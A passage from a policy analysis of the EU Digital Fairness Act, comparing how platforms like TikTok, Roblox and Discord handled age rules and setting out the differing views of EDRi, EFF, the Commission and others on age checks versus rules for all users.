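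Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, in full effect since September 2021, explicitly lets companies choose between establishing users' ages with a level of certainty that fits the risks and applying the code's protections to everyone. Shortly before that date, YouTube said it would turn off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17, and Instagram began asking users who had never given a birthday to enter one. Both companies preferred to separate minors from adults, but they relied mainly on the ages users declared.

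Companies have used stronger methods under broader duties to protect children. In January 2026, TikTok announced that it would introduce a system across Europe to find accounts that probably belong to children under 13. The system analyses profile information, videos and behaviour on every account, though most users never notice, and moderators review the accounts it flags. If TikTok removes an account by mistake, the user can appeal with a face scan, a payment card or an identity document.

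Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s led to a similar mix. According to Slaughter and May, ten major platforms risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Before the ban began, the regulator said it did not expect platforms to verify every user's age. Meta started with accounts that its existing information suggested belonged to under-16s, and let people challenge a wrong decision with a face scan or a document.

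The best evidence for Macon's argument comes from companies that went further than most governments required. In January 2026, Roblox, which was facing many lawsuits over children's safety, began requiring players around the world to pass an age check, usually a face scan, before they could chat. In February, Discord announced that it would give users everywhere a teenager's settings until it had confirmed they were adults. It expected to recognise most adults from information it already had. Users protested, and Discord postponed the plan within weeks.

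These cases suggest that a trader's response depends on the kind of duty. When a duty depended on what companies knew about a user's age, they mostly used the ages they already had. When they had to keep children away from something, or feared lawsuits if they failed, they estimated ages and sometimes asked for proof. Articles 12 and 13 of the DFA are duties of the first kind, while the rules on games directed at minors are closer to the second. The DFA would therefore probably lead many more businesses to ask for a birth date, and some game studios to ask for better proof. Little in these cases suggests that ordinary shops and news sites would demand identity documents.

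However, these cases come mostly from large companies, which can build a model to estimate ages and pay lawyers to defend it. A small studio might buy a ready-made age check because it is the easiest thing to show an inspector. Age checks have also become cheaper and more familiar since 2021, so older cases may understate how readily companies would use them now.

### How EDRi and EFF differ from Reclaim The Net

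EDRi also expects the DFA to increase the demand for age checks, but proposes a different remedy. Domínguez de Olazábal told Ströbele Romero that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, with extra protection for children where really necessary. She warned that rules for minors alone would lead to age checks in more places, but did not claim that nearly everyone would face one.

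EDRi's *Why age verification misses the mark and puts everyone at risk* explains that to find the minors among its users, a service has to check the adults too, and that anyone who cannot or will not prove their age is treated as a child. A rule that applies to all users avoids this problem. If no player could buy a loot box, the studio in the example would have no reason to ask anyone's age.

EDRi therefore wants the DFA to restrict companies more. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026), in *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, also want services to offer a version without personalisation by default. They add that age limits would not protect children from harm that reaches them through other people, such as advertising aimed at their families.

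Companies might resist a ban for all ages because of its cost. For the studio, it would cost €3.4 million, more than six times as much as checking every player's age. EDRi similarly warns that platforms will prefer age gates because they are easier to introduce than a new design or business model. A general ban would also take card packs away from adults who enjoy opening them. EDRi's argument is weaker for features that harm children much more than adults.

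EDRi calls California's Digital Age Assurance Act promising, though in need of more work, because it limits the amount and sensitivity of the data involved. Under that law, the person who sets up a device for a child enters the child's age, and the operating system passes only an age band to apps. A similar signal could give a European studio reasonable certainty that a player is a minor without a separate check. It would be only as reliable as the age entered, but adults would not have to show a passport to every app.

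The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote *Digital Fairness in the EU* before the proposal appeared. It recommends limiting the use of personal data by default instead of turning to "invasive age verification". A shop that profiled visitors only at their request would not need to know which of them were minors. EFF also wants websites to respect automatic privacy signals, which let people refuse tracking through a single browser setting.

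EFF's solution would work well for advertising and personalised prices, but less well for loot boxes, because a game can sell a random reward without knowing anything about the buyer. EDRi's general rules would cover loot boxes, so the two positions are complementary.

Macon, by contrast, objects to the age checks he expects the DFA to cause. EDRi and EFF also dislike such checks, but they want a digital fairness law and are trying to shape it. EFF has directed its sharpest criticism at the EU KIDS Act, the more obvious target because it would actually require checks. Schmon (2026) warns in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the law would put online services behind age gates and undermine all users' privacy.

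### The case for separate rules for minors

As in the dispute over defaults, the Commission's answer to EDRi is that adults should be able to choose. Ströbele Romero reported that a Commission official told journalists personalised advertising would remain a "lawful business model". A law that respects adults' choices while protecting children has to treat the two groups differently. The Commission can also argue that the threshold of reasonable certainty and the clause on extra data prevent this different treatment from becoming a general duty to check ages.

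The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's narrow reading of these bans supports the Commission's legal position. It is a better guide than Macon's prediction to what an authority could demand under Articles 12 and 13, but it is less useful for predicting what a cautious company might do voluntarily.

*Children protection online in the EU* (2025), by the consumer group BEUC, called for a ban on tracking-based advertising to minors by all traders, not just online platforms, and a ban on features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling that exploit children's vulnerabilities. According to Petrov, BEUC welcomed the DFA as a way to give people back control of their time and money online. The European Commission cites the co-chairs of its special panel on child safety online, who saw the DFA as a key opportunity to make children's protection central to consumer law.

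Some child-safety groups are closer to EDRi than to the Commission on the use of age checks. ECPAT, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, has argued that adapting a website for all its users is often better than checking their ages. EDRi quotes this statement and says that the children's rights group 5Rights agrees.

Some members of Parliament want broader age checks than the Commission does. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported in November that the consumer protection committee backed the Commission's work on age assurance that preserves privacy. During the same debate, according to EDRi, members of the centre-right EPP proposed mandatory age assurance for devices, app stores, social networks and other online services, while the Greens and the Left rejected mandatory age verification. An amendment like the EPP's proposal would make Macon's conclusion much more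 accurate, though not for the reason he gives.

The safeguards against age checks also leave some children less protected, such as teenagers who read a news site anonymously. Lowering the threshold would protect more of them but give publishers more reason to check everyone's age. Turning profiling off by default, as EFF suggests, would protect them without age checks, but publishers would lose some of the income they now earn from profiling adults.
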